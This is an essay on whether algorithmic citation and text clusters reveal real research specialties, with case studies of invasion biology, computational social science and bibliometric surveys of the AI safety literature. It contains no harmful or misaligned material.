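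Sociologists of science have two main theories of why authors cite. According to the normative theory, authors cite to acknowledge work that influenced them, so a reference list records what they used. According to the social constructivist theory, authors cite to persuade, so they choose works their readers consider authoritative. On this second theory, a cluster would show which works people respect, whether or not anyone built on them.

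Clustering can still work when authors cite to persuade. They have to choose works that their intended readers respect, so their reference lists still show whom they are writing for. Small and Greenlee also found in 1980 that authors who cite the same work largely give it the same meaning. Individual citing quirks mostly cancel out over hundreds of papers, but habits shared by a whole field do not. If every introduction cites the same manifesto, the field will look united whatever its members do afterwards.

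Researchers who cite the same works do not necessarily work on the same problem. Held and Velden (2022), in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of scientific fields?*, distinguish five things that a citation can concern: a research problem, an object of study, a method, a theory, or the relevance of the research outside the field. Small and Griffith's muscle and tumour researchers shared only a method. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, cite a finding that citations within clusters serve different functions from citations between clusters, so an algorithm does not mix the five at random. But a cluster may form around something other than a problem. In invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range, clusters form mostly around the organism.

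### From shared problems to a group

Sociologists began testing the link between clusters and groups soon after the first co-citation maps appeared. Daniel Sullivan, Hywel White and Edward Barboni had spent two years collecting data on weak interactions, a specialty in particle physics. In *Co-Citation Analyses of Science* they used it to evaluate three claims by Small and his colleagues: that clusters reflect the cognitive structure of specialties, that the authors who cite a cluster are the specialty's current publishing members, and that a cluster's growth measures the specialty's growth as long as the thresholds stay the same.

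The boldest claim is that anyone who cites at least one pair of the clustered works in a given year is a member of the specialty. By that definition, an outsider who mentions two famous papers in passing would count as a member, and a long-standing researcher in the specialty who cited only new work that year would not.

Small and Sweeney (1985) later conceded in *Clustering the Science Citation Index* that fixed thresholds had favoured fields with many papers and heavy referencing. Lower thresholds and normalised co-citation counts produced more clusters in the less cited fields, but the bias towards biomedicine remained. Small and Sweeney also cite Martha Dean's finding that biomedicine's representation in the yearly clusters had increased during the 1970s. A cluster can therefore grow because authors in its field cite more, even if no new researchers join the specialty.

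The critics still used citations. In *Month-by-Month Co-Citation Analysis*, Sullivan and colleagues (1980) followed research on weak interactions from 1971 to 1975, when most of the field's physicists turned to a theory that unified the weak force with electromagnetism. They found the method useful for tracing ideas in a specialty whose existence they had established by other means.

David Edge, who had studied new fields with the sociologist Michael Mulkay, objected to the whole approach. He argued in 1979 that citations record formal communication, while much of what holds a group together is informal. He also thought that adding up thousands of reference lists hides the differences in how members see their own field, which sociologists most want to understand. Even with better clustering, answering these objections requires comparing clusters with independent evidence of social ties.

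In 1977, Nicholas Mullins and three colleagues found that co-citation clusters were associated with social networks. A later thesis, *The cognitive structure of cocitation clusters associated with scientific specialties*, returned to two of the biology groups they had studied. One of these groups studied the Australia antigen, which was the subject of a small but convincing cluster on the 1974 map. Mullins had also listed the leaders of two emerging groups of sociologists in 1972, and co-citations from 1972 to 1981 separated 21 of these authors into the same two groups.

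This is the strongest support for the argument, because the evidence about people did not come from the citations, but it covers only a few groups. The test on sociologists also began with the leaders of two groups that Mullins had already identified, which is much easier than discovering an unknown group among thousands of authors. The results show that a cluster can match a social group, but not how often this happens.

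In other fields, citation communities and co-authorship groups match poorly. *A review on the use of complex networks in science education research* (2026) found a connected citation network of 6,592 authors with more than 32,000 links. Three of its 21 communities were large, and they centred on network science, how people learn, and argumentation. The co-authorship network consisted of many small groups with little connection to each other. The review concludes that these groups draw on a partly shared intellectual foundation. But some of that foundation is methodological, such as Mark Newman's work, so sharing it is weak evidence that the groups know each other.

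According to *Scale-free identity*, research on social networks has a fairly coherent vocabulary, but its co-citation network has several separate cores. Social psychologists treat a network mainly as a source of support, economic sociologists as an ingredient of social capital, and complexity scientists as an example of a complex network. The social psychologists and complexity scientists share the fewest words and are also divided in the co-authorship network. An analyst who looked only at the vocabulary could easily mistake all three groups for one community.

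Some studies avoid the problem by defining a group more loosely. *Finding scientific communities in citation graphs*, by Chandrasekharan, Zaka and colleagues, describes an invisible college as a small group of scientists working on a problem of common interest. Under that definition, nobody has to check whether the members are in contact. The definition in the first section requires more, because otherwise the physicists and social network analysts who both studied small worlds would count as colleagues.

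### Testing the algorithms

An algorithm may fail to find a group that exists. To test this, an analyst needs a ground truth, an independent account of which papers belong together. In *Challenges to the validity of topic reconstruction* (2021), Held, Laudel and Gläser constructed ground truths for topics in atomic, molecular and optical physics. They clustered the papers by direct citation and by bibliographic coupling, using both the Leiden algorithm and Infomap for each.

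None of the four combinations reproduced the ground truths consistently. No combination found all of the small topics at any single resolution setting, and none found the medium-sized topics at all. An analyst who adjusts the resolution until one familiar topic comes out right therefore has little reason to trust the unfamiliar clusters next to it, which are the ones that matter in a search for new specialties.

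*Ground truth?* (2016), which compares communities of physics manuscripts with an external classification, notes that community detection does well on benchmark networks, but that in many real networks the communities it finds differ significantly from the external classification.

Held and Velden (2019), in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, looked for a whole specialty on a map of science. They collected papers on invasion biology with a query that researchers in the field had written, and kept the 25,680 that formed the giant component of the citation network. They located these papers on a map that divides more than 20 million publications into 4,047 clusters. The invasion papers made up more than half of only one cluster, on invasive plants (53 per cent). They made up 34, 17 and 17 per cent of three clusters on aquatic invasions.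 These four clusters held about a third of the invasion papers. The rest were scattered over hundreds of clusters in which invasion biology was a small minority.

Someone reading this map without prior knowledge would find researchers who study crayfish and researchers who study invasive plants, but probably not invasion biology. This may be partly because the query included phrases such as "exotic species" and "introduced species", which an ecologist can use without being an invasion biologist. Held and Velden say their conclusion depends on trusting the query. But if the query is roughly right, the map fails to show a specialty that has its own name, theories and experts.

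The clusters reflected a real pattern in the papers' citations, but they grouped the papers by subject. When Held and Velden clustered the invasion papers separately, almost 25 per cent again fell into a group on invasive plants, which agrees with experts' view that studies of land plants dominate the field. Smaller clusters on the map of science followed organisms, such as crabs, oysters and jellyfish, or places, such as the Mediterranean and Antarctica.

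Bascur and colleagues asked which kinds of subject such maps represent best. They used 2.9 million biomedical papers and 10,191 subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. For each heading, they selected the clusters with the most papers on it until these covered a set share of the heading's papers. They then calculated the selection's precision, which they call purity, as the share of all papers in the selected clusters that have the heading. Suppose a heading has 1,000 papers. The cluster with the most of them has 300 among its 400 papers, and the next has 200 among its 600. Together, the two clusters cover half of the heading's papers, with a purity of 500 / 1,000 = 50 per cent.

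The maps represented diseases, organisms, anatomy, psychology, and medical techniques and equipment best. They represented fields of natural science, places, information science, and health care and occupations worst. The ranking was the same for citation and text maps, although citation maps represented diseases and organisms better than text maps did when the clusters were small.

The poor result for scientific fields suggests that clusters may not correspond well to communities, because a field is closer to a community than a disease is. But this is limited evidence, since a heading such as "Cardiology" may apply only to papers about cardiology as a profession, not to everything cardiologists write. The headings also describe the content of papers, so even a perfect match with them would not show whether the researchers in a cluster form a community.

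### More than one right answer

Clusters can disagree with a ground truth because the same papers can be grouped correctly in more than one way. Suppose a field has 400 papers: 100 field studies of crabs, 100 experiments on crabs, 100 field studies of plants and 100 experiments on plants. Sorting them by organism gives two groups of 200, and so does sorting them by method. An algorithm that sorts them perfectly by organism will do no better than chance if the ground truth groups them by method.

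Leto Peel, Daniel Larremore and Aaron Clauset argued in 2017 that the labels that come with a network's nodes, such as subject categories, are one description of those nodes and need not be what produced the links. In their best-known example, a karate club that split in two after a dispute, the friendship network can be divided by faction or into a few well-connected leaders and everyone else. They also proved that no community detection algorithm is best for every network. If an algorithm's groups fail to match the labels, it may have performed badly, the labels may have little to do with the links, or the algorithm may have found another real division.

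Several teams clustered the same 111,616 astrophysics records, and *Comparison of Topic Extraction Approaches* (2017), by Velden, Boyack, Gläser and their colleagues, compares the results with each other rather than with a ground truth, because it assumes that several perspectives on the field are equally valid. This avoids declaring one team right by an arbitrary standard, but the comparison could show only where the methods differ, not whether any of them had found the communities of astrophysicists.

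Rafols (2025), in *Towards multiple ontologies in science mapping*, goes further and argues that science has no single natural structure. His main example is a map of mental health research for a Swedish funding agency. He and his colleagues selected the 380 of 4,013 clusters in which at least 10 per cent of the papers concerned mental health, yet about 20 per cent of the mental health papers lay outside them. The selected clusters followed no common principle. Some were about disorders such as autism, and others about social conditions such as homelessness, substances such as ketamine, or methods such as brain imaging. Dementia research had separate clusters for psychiatric diagnosis, biochemistry and caregiving, while most research on bipolar disorder was in one cluster.

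Rafols considers this mixture a fault and recommends choosing a single principle that suits the question, such as sorting everything by disorder. That makes sense for a funder who wants to know how much money goes to each disorder. It is less convincing as an objection to treating clusters as specialties, because research communities do not form around a single principle either, and a list of clusters that mixes principles could describe them accurately. Brain-imaging researchers may form a community because they use the same machine, and autism researchers because they study the same diagnosis, while the biochemists and the caregiving researchers who work on dementia may well not know each other.

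Analysts can also use the existence of several right answers to excuse any result. If they take every mismatch to mean that the algorithm has found some other valid structure, no test can count against it. Claiming that a cluster is a specialty avoids this problem because it commits the analyst to one ground truth, namely who works with whom, who uses whose work and who recognises whom. A mismatch with the library's subject headings therefore does not refute the claim, but evidence that the authors have never heard of each other does.

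Most analysts try to settle whether a cluster is a specialty by showing the map to experts. Leydesdorff doubted the value of this because he thought experts tend either to reject a map outright or to find reasons for whatever it contains. Diana Hicks, who had criticised the use of co-citation in *Limitations of co-citation analysis as a tool for science policy* (1987), compared experts' approval with people's agreement with astrological descriptions, which are general enough to fit what readers already believe. Rafols reports both warnings and adds that Boyack and Klavans have tested clusters by giving researchers cards with each cluster's keywords, journals and main authors, but have not published this validation in full. Mixing in cards for made-up clusters would show whether the researchers can tell them from the real ones. Small's collagen survey asked about the field before revealing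 anything about the clusters, so respondents could not fit their answers to the clusters.

Experts may not have a clear map of their field to compare with the algorithm's. In a doctoral thesis on invasion biology, Martin Enders surveyed experts and found that they had no consistent picture of the field. But two methods of analysing co-citations of the key papers behind its major hypotheses each produced a clear map. Clear clusters therefore do not show that researchers see the field that way. Invasion biology may still be a specialty, because people can recognise each other as colleagues while disagreeing about how their hypotheses fit together.

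### The scale of a specialty

Science is usually described as a set of nested levels. Rafols, following Boyack and colleagues, lists 10 to 30 fields, 200 to 500 disciplines, about 8,000 specialties and 100,000 problems. But Klavans and Boyack estimate that there are also 100,000 communities of about a hundred people each. The same level can therefore be read as problems or as communities. Dividing the same authors among 8,000 specialties would give an average of 1,250 people, so the size of a specialty differs more than twelvefold depending on which level is counted as specialties.

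A cluster that appears at several scales is a better candidate for a specialty than one that appears at only one, and finding such clusters is one argument for the scale chosen. When Held and Velden ran the Leiden algorithm on the invasion papers, once for six clusters and once for sixteen, the clusters on marine invasions and on trees and their pests stayed largely intact. Other clusters split into narrower ones, although the method does not force the two results to nest.

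A cluster may persist only because few other papers cite work on its subject. Havemann and colleagues argue that topics are local, in that they are topics mainly to the researchers who work on them. This is another reason to doubt that one setting can suit a whole database. An analyst can reasonably defend one cluster at one scale with evidence about its authors, but that evidence does not support the thousands of other clusters on the same map.

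### Cohesion and separation

People who ask whether a field has "come together" or "broken up" often confuse two properties. Internal cohesion is how closely a group's members are linked to each other, and outward separation is how sharply the group is divided from everyone else. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a group doubles in size and its members cite more papers of every kind, so that cohesion can rise through the added links inside the group while separation falls through the added links to outsiders.

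| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the group | 100 | 200 |
| Citations to papers inside the group | 600 | 1,600 |
| Citations to papers outside it | 400 | 2,400 |
| Inside citations per paper | 6 | 8 |
| Share of possible inside links that exist | 12% | 8% |
| Share of citations that stay inside | 60% | 40% |

The average paper cites more of the group's work than before, so cohesion has increased by that measure. The share of possible links that actually exist has fallen, but only because doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Separation has declined by any standard, because most citations now go to papers outside the group. An algorithm that looks for groups with denser links inside than outside may stop finding this one, even though its members now use each other's results more.

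A specialty needs some cohesion, since its members use each other's results, but it needs much less separation from other fields. Statisticians who specialise in medical trials, for example, can form a close community while mostly citing medical research. Clustering is therefore biased towards specialties with few links to other fields, and a new specialty that draws on several disciplines is likely to be less separate than most.

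### Computational social science

Computational social science uses large datasets and computer models to study social questions. It has its own journals, conferences and handbook, so its members recognise it as a field. *Computational social science* (Watts and Lazer, 2025), a history in the handbook by two of those members, traces the field from computer simulations of interacting individuals in the late 1990s, through the growth of social websites, to the present. Three bibliometric studies of the field seem to contradict each other.

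Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Division to Unity*, looked for the field in the text of 11 million sociology, economics, political science and psychology papers published from 1990 to 2021. They trained a classifier on 2,500 papers from seven of the field's journals and conferences and a similar number of ordinary social science papers, then used it to label the rest. They computed an embedding for every paper and, in each discipline, compared the centre of the papers labelled as part of the field with the centre of the others. The two centres were almost identical until 2000. They then moved apart, most of all in sociology, before moving closer again from the mid-2010s in every discipline except economics.

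Bao and colleagues also measured density. They took the 5,000 papers nearest the centre of the labelled papers and divided the share of labelled papers among them by the share among all papers that year. The score rose until 2014 and then fell. They conclude that the field at first had no distinct identity, formed a recognisable cluster by 2014, and then blended into the social sciences.

Classification errors could explain part of the early history. In the test, the classifier wrongly labelled 3.6 per cent of ordinary papers. If it did the same in 1990, and 1 per cent of papers truly belonged to the field, then out of 10,000 papers it would have labelled about 99 correctly and 356 wrongly. Nearly four-fifths of the labelled papers would have been ordinary social science, so their centre would have been close to that of the other papers. If the true share were 8 per cent, less than a third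 of the labels would be wrong. The cluster could therefore seem to form partly because the labels became more accurate as the field grew.

Growth may also have contributed to the later fall in density. If the field has 2 per cent of all papers and 40 per cent of the 5,000 nearest its centre, its score is 20. If it grows to 8 per cent of all papers and 80 per cent of the nearest 5,000, the score drops to 10, even though its share of the nearest papers has doubled. The distance between centres is not limited in this way, and it also indicates blending. But a centre is an average over everyone with the label, so a close community from 2014 could still exist among many newcomers who apply computational methods to the usual questions of their own disciplines.

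In *The emergence of computational social science*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and Reijula (2026) tracked co-citations from 2000 to 2020 among the key authors the field cites. Network science stayed central throughout, but these authors increasingly formed clusters and the average path between them grew longer. The researchers conclude that the field is splitting into loosely connected communities.

A longer average path is weak evidence by itself, because paths also lengthen as a network grows. In a random network of $N$ authors with $k$ links each, the average path is about $\ln N / \ln k$, so with ten links per author it rises from 2 to 3 when the network grows from 100 authors to 1,000. The increase in clustering is more convincing, because clustering falls when a random network grows and the number of links per author stays the same. But longer reference lists also create more triangles in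 a co-citation network, so part of the increase may come from how authors cite.

A third study, *Less Fragmented but Highly Centralized* (2023), linked papers by their shared references. It found the field highly centralised but less fragmented than people often assume, partly because many papers cite the same high-impact articles.

| Study | What it links | Main property measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
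| Bao and colleagues | Papers with similar text | Separation from the social sciences | Rises until about 2014, then falls |
| *The emergence of computational social science* | Key authors whom papers cite together | Cohesion of the intellectual base | Falls from 2000 to 2020 |
| *Less Fragmented but Highly Centralized* | Papers that share references | Cohesion of the research front | Higher than often assumed |

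The choice of link alone can make a literature look united or divided. Suppose three groups publish four papers each. Every paper cites the same two works as the rest of its group, plus one manifesto that all three groups cite. In the coupling network, all 66 pairs of papers are linked because they all cite the manifesto. In the co-citation network of the seven cited works, only 9 of 21 possible links exist, and the three groups are visible around the manifesto. Without the manifesto, both networks split into three pieces.

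Computational social science may well resemble this example. *Mapping the Emerging Field of Computational Social Science* finds that the field's most influential literature is mostly programmatic, devoted to defining the field and establishing its legitimacy. Authors who cite the same manifesto place themselves in the same field but do not necessarily work on the same problem, so their shared citations may be better evidence of mutual recognition than of shared work.

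Other differences come from what each study covers. Bao and colleagues left out papers labelled as communication research, although they call that discipline a significant driver of the field, and their four disciplines do not include computer science or physics. Physicists who study networks could therefore be central to the co-citation map but almost absent from the text map. The co-citation study also describes a trend over twenty years, whereas the claim of less fragmentation compares the field with people's assumptions about it. Both findings could be true if the field has become more fragmented but is still less fragmented than people assume.

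All three findings could therefore be correct. As computational methods spread through sociology, political science and economics, the people using them would increasingly cite leading authors in their own disciplines. The field would become less separate from those disciplines and its intellectual base would divide, while most of its papers kept citing the same few famous articles.

By 2021 the classifier labelled 8 to 9 per cent of all sociology papers as computational social science, far too many for a group whose members know each other. The field's growing fragmentation may mean that it is breaking up, or that specialties are forming inside it. Either would produce more clusters and longer paths, so distinguishing them would require finding out whether the authors within each cluster treat each other as colleagues.

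## AI safety research mapped by citations and text

AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm, is harder to map than computational social science. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no category in the main research repositories. Researchers who map it must therefore set their own rules for which papers count, and the resulting collections range from 383 papers to about 56,000.

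In most studies, the analyst collects papers already identified as AI safety research and then looks for clusters among them. The clusters can show how the collection divides by subject, but they can't show that the papers belong together, because the analyst grouped them in advance. Testing whether they belong together requires clustering a much wider literature without using the label, then checking which clusters contain the safety papers.

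### AI safety on a map of all science

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) started from a map that groups papers from every field by their citations. The map came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown research centre behind ETO. Toner and Acharya looked for three subjects on it. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people instead of having programmers specify it.

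Toner and Acharya used keywords only to find candidate clusters. In 42 clusters, at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5 per cent contained a term such as "adversarial example" or "interpretab*". They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. One of the rejected subjects was spelling correction, which was probably included because of the keyword "error correction". They then read a random sample of abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which less than 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

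| Subject | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% |

The low 5 per cent threshold let the method pick up papers that use other words for the same subject, which a keyword search would miss. The relevance figures are rough, however, since one reward-learning cluster is listed at 81 per cent in the main text and 56 per cent in the appendix.

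The best candidate for a specialty among the eight is research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In one well-known case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a school bus made a model classify it as an ostrich. One cluster of 4,406 papers dealt almost entirely with this subject, and the robustness clusters as a whole had hardly any papers before 2014. The reward-learning clusters were older and came from robotics. Their most cited work was a 2009 review of how robots learn from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya thought much of this research aimed to make robots more responsive to their users, so the researchers may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety.

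None of the eight clusters was about AI safety as such. A ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, which Toner and Acharya describe in an appendix and estimate to be 41 per cent relevant, came closest. Its most cited work was *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's popular book about machines overtaking human intelligence. The second most cited was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that turned philosophical worries about AI into technical problems for researchers. The citation map grouped this paper with books about the future of AI rather than with technical work on robustness or interpretability.

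This separation is partly due to the small size of the clusters. The map's nearly 2,000 AI clusters contained over 1.9 million papers, or about 950 each, so a field of 15,000 papers would almost certainly be split across several clusters. Whether those clusters would merge at a coarser level depends on how often their papers cite each other, and Toner and Acharya do not report this. Their result is evidence against one closely knit specialty, but not against a looser field that contains several.

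CSET rebuilt the map before the brief came out, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Toner and Acharya found a fairly similar cluster on the new map for each one, which suggests that the subjects were not just a product of one clustering run. *The state of global AI safety research* (ETO, 2024) lists data poisoning, explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent safety clusters on the updated map. The last two appear because ETO counts bias as a safety problem, whereas Toner and Acharya had not looked for it.

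The *S2ORC Safety* dataset takes a similar approach with text. It clusters a large collection of computer science papers by their embeddings, then uses a language model to select the clusters that concern safety and to screen the individual papers, leaving 16,806. Both projects formed their clusters without reference to AI safety, then used a definition of the field to select the relevant ones.

### Fields made of keywords

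Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early quantitative survey of the field. They ran 13 keyword queries on Scopus and two other databases, covering 1985 to 2019, and adjusted the queries until about 90 per cent of the results they sampled were relevant. They found rapid growth since 2015 and named interpretability as its most important source. They give no total number of papers, but 3,052 had the keyword "machine learning".

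The journals with the most papers on technical AI safety in this collection were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, which publish all kinds of applied computing. Decision trees appeared as a keyword 1,017 times and fuzzy systems 929 times. Both are old techniques that produce rules people can read, so papers about them often use the word "interpretable". One of the queries accepted any record containing both that word and "artificial intelligence". Checking a sample would not reveal the problem if the checkers asked only whether each paper was about interpretability. Juric and colleagues interpreted the fuzzy systems papers as a sign that researchers were starting to combine these systems with deep learning. More likely, the query had brought in an existing literature, and the label "AI safety" made it look like part of a new field.

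*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong, had the same difficulty with preprints. The word "interpretability" matched almost all of general machine learning, so the author replaced it with narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders". The number of papers matching these terms rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025.

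A precise term can also spread beyond the specialty it came from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, appeared in 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes the increase to the method becoming standard practice outside safety research. Counting the keyword alone would therefore overstate how much this branch of AI safety grew.

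*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a much narrower search, which found 608 Scopus documents from 1995 to June 2025 with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. About four-fifths dated from 2021 or later. A map of keywords that often occur together showed technical subjects such as adversarial attacks, a group on ethics and governance, and another on existential risk and superintelligence.

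This rule works only if people who work on AI safety use the phrase, and many do not. Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters include a 2015 paper on adversarial examples with more than 6,000 citations, while the most cited document in the Scopus collection has 104. The collection's 20 most cited documents include a review of methods for estimating the charge of aircraft batteries but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", presumably because it is a preprint, although Azmi and colleagues cite it themselves.

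A single author can shape the rankings in a collection this small. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford for first place at 25 documents, ahead of Carnegie Mellon with 17 and Berkeley with 16. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at Louisville, is also credited with 25. On ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles and Louisville is not in the top ten.

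A keyword search can exaggerate the size of a literature. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) started with 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of research on language processing, where "alignment" can also mean matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. Requiring at least two keywords left 1,089 papers. The researchers narrowed these to 790 and had annotators read every title and abstract. Only 497 focused on AI alignment, less than half the number the keyword search had returned. The researchers kept 281 that dealt with text and with the social side of alignment.

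### Is AI safety a continuation of safety engineering?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a manually screened collection of papers to argue that AI safety continues the older engineering work that made aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They object to the view that the field is mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

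Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with "safe*", "robust*" or "align*" and with a word for some stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "data*". The search found 2,666 papers. I would expect many more from such common words, so some further limit probably applied. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They then read the papers and removed those that were not about AI, did not state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, or 14 per cent.

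They linked terms that occurred in the same title or abstract and found four clusters, each of which they matched with an older field.

| Cluster of terms | Typical subjects | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human and social concerns | Trust, accountability, assurance | Safety in aviation and medicine |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Controlling a system that learns by trial and error | Control theory |
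| Supervised learning | Classifying correctly despite noise and outliers | Reliability engineering |
| Adversarial attacks and defence | Protecting neural networks from manipulation | Cybersecurity |

The choice of search words may have produced some of this resemblance. Statisticians and engineers have long called a method "robust" if errors in the data do little harm to its results, so a search for "robust*" would include their work. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers. Restricting the search mainly to peer-reviewed research also excluded much of the writing on existential risk, which appears on forums. Leaving out papers about a single application would have biased the sample the other way, because it removed studies of cars or power grids, which are probably closest to traditional safety engineering.

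A more basic problem is that similar subjects do not show that one field grew out of another. If AI safety grew out of control theory and reliability engineering, its papers should cite work from those fields, and some of its authors should have come from them. A map of terms contains neither kind of evidence. Measuring bibliographic coupling between the 383 papers and a sample from older safety journals would be a better test. The study does support the more modest claim that a substantial body of peer-reviewed research has safety as its stated motive and deals with the failures of existing systems.

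### Safety and ethics on one map

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), compared AI safety with AI ethics, which has dealt mainly with discrimination and other harms to people from systems already in use. Their ethics collection consists of all 1,770 papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they added 1,397 papers to the 383 from their earlier study. The added papers came from individual researchers and from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The collection ends in July 2025.

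The two vocabularies were clearly different. Words about injustice and facial recognition were typical of the ethics papers, while words about catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks were typical of the safety papers. One researcher also sorted every paper by hand into up to three detailed risk categories. The two collections shared several concerns, such as unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* uses co-authorship to examine whether ethics and safety researchers also work together.

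The division between the two collections is partly artificial because one is based on conferences and the other mostly on employers and named individuals. "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", presented at AIES in 2018, is among the most cited AI safety papers in the collection of Azmi and colleagues, but it counts as an ethics paper under the 2026 rule.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also computed embeddings of the abstracts and found that the two sets became more similar over time, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. They suggest that the fields may be converging, but add that AI writing tools could have made the prose more alike.

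The safety papers could also have become more like the ethics papers because their source changed, even if no researcher changed subject. The database search behind the 383 papers ended in November 2023, so nearly all later safety papers must have come from the list of laboratories and individuals. Many of these laboratories, like ethics researchers, study chatbots and other systems that the public uses. Repeating the comparison with only the laboratory papers would help to settle whether this happened.

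### From hundreds to tens of thousands

ETO has the largest count. It lists 11,829 AI safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024 and says these are 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles in all. American output grew by 66 per cent over the period, Chinese output by 365 per cent and Indian output by 1,481 per cent. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI research in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10 per cent of all AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles, of which about 3 per cent are on safety.

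A classifier selected these articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and two people who labelled the same article agreed 75 per cent of the time. In a test, the classifier had a precision of 73 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent. Its precision may be lower across the full AI literature, where safety papers are rare, because ETO drew some of the labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where they are common. If the classifier wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other 1.95 million articles, about 19,500 of the 56,000 are mistakes.

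ETO's older and newer figures are also hard to compare. Its 2024 post reported about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, of which 40 per cent, or about 12,000, had American authors. The American figure for 2019 to 2024 is slightly lower, although American output was growing. Either the two percentages use different totals, or the data changed. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that ETO has dropped the Web of Science as a source and revised how it classifies research.

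The definition has an even larger effect than the data. ETO deliberately uses a broad definition that includes bias, explainability and robustness in any AI system. It normally leaves out research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not qualify. Under Silva's narrower definition, which puts bias under ethics, the ten conferences had 2,182 safety papers, also about 3 per cent of their total. The similar percentages are a coincidence, because the two projects count different kinds of papers in different literatures. In 2020, Juric and colleagues separated safety from ethics in almost the opposite way, putting fairness under technical safety and existential risk under ethics.

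| Study | Safety papers | Rule for including a paper | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | 383 | Database search, then reading | Safety research is mostly peer reviewed and states its motive |
| *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* | 497 | Two keywords, then reading | Alignment papers share a vocabulary |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the record | Researchers use the phrase |
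| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) | 1,780 | The earlier 383, plus selected laboratories and individuals | The analyst knows who works in the field |
| Silva | 2,182 | A language model's label | The field publishes at large conferences |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 | Membership of a chosen citation cluster | Papers linked by citations share a purpose |
| *S2ORC Safety* | 16,806 | A language model's approval of the cluster and the paper | Computer science contains the field |
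| ETO | about 56,000 | A trained classifier | An abstract shows whether a paper is about safety |

The smaller collections are not just the core of the larger ones. The aircraft battery review is among the 608 papers but would be hard to justify under ETO's definition, and most papers on adversarial examples are among Toner and Acharya's 15,197 but not the 608. A larger count also isn't evidence of a larger specialty, because a classifier can give two papers the same label even if their authors have never read each other's work. ETO's 56,000 articles could come from one community, from many, or largely from people who belong to none.

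### Forum posts and company reports

Much of the early discussion of AI safety took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and never entered a citation database. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call these forums central for some communities but excluded them from both studies. In the 2026 study, they did so because posts usually lack useful metadata. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that scattering ideas across blogs and comments makes people more likely to reinvent them. They also mentioned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had decided not to publish most of its work, which would therefore be missing from any database.

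Jan Kirchner and colleagues included forum posts as well as papers when they clustered the alignment literature in 2022. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises their five clusters:

- agent alignment, on systems that act in a real or simulated environment
- tool alignment, on systems that classify, predict or generate
- value alignment, on finding out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it
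- foundational work, on theory to guide the rest
- AI governance, on the social and political side

Kirchner and colleagues started with writing already about alignment, so their clusters show divisions within alignment research but not whether it is separate from the rest of AI. The divisions are not sharp, since *Ten Hard Problems* lists the same work on adversarial training under both agent and tool alignment. Their foundational theory cluster has no counterpart among the four term clusters of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh or the eight citation clusters of Toner and Acharya. A likely reason is that Kirchner and colleagues included forum posts, although the three studies also differ in method.

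Company research is easy to miss despite its influence. Anthropic, for example, publishes a series of long interpretability papers on its own website. Databases that cover preprints, such as ETO's, include the many company papers on preprint servers, but not work that exists only on a company's site. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses the companies' own publications to estimate what share of their research concerns safety. A collection built this way depends on which companies the analyst thinks to include, just as a keyword search depends on which words the analyst chooses.

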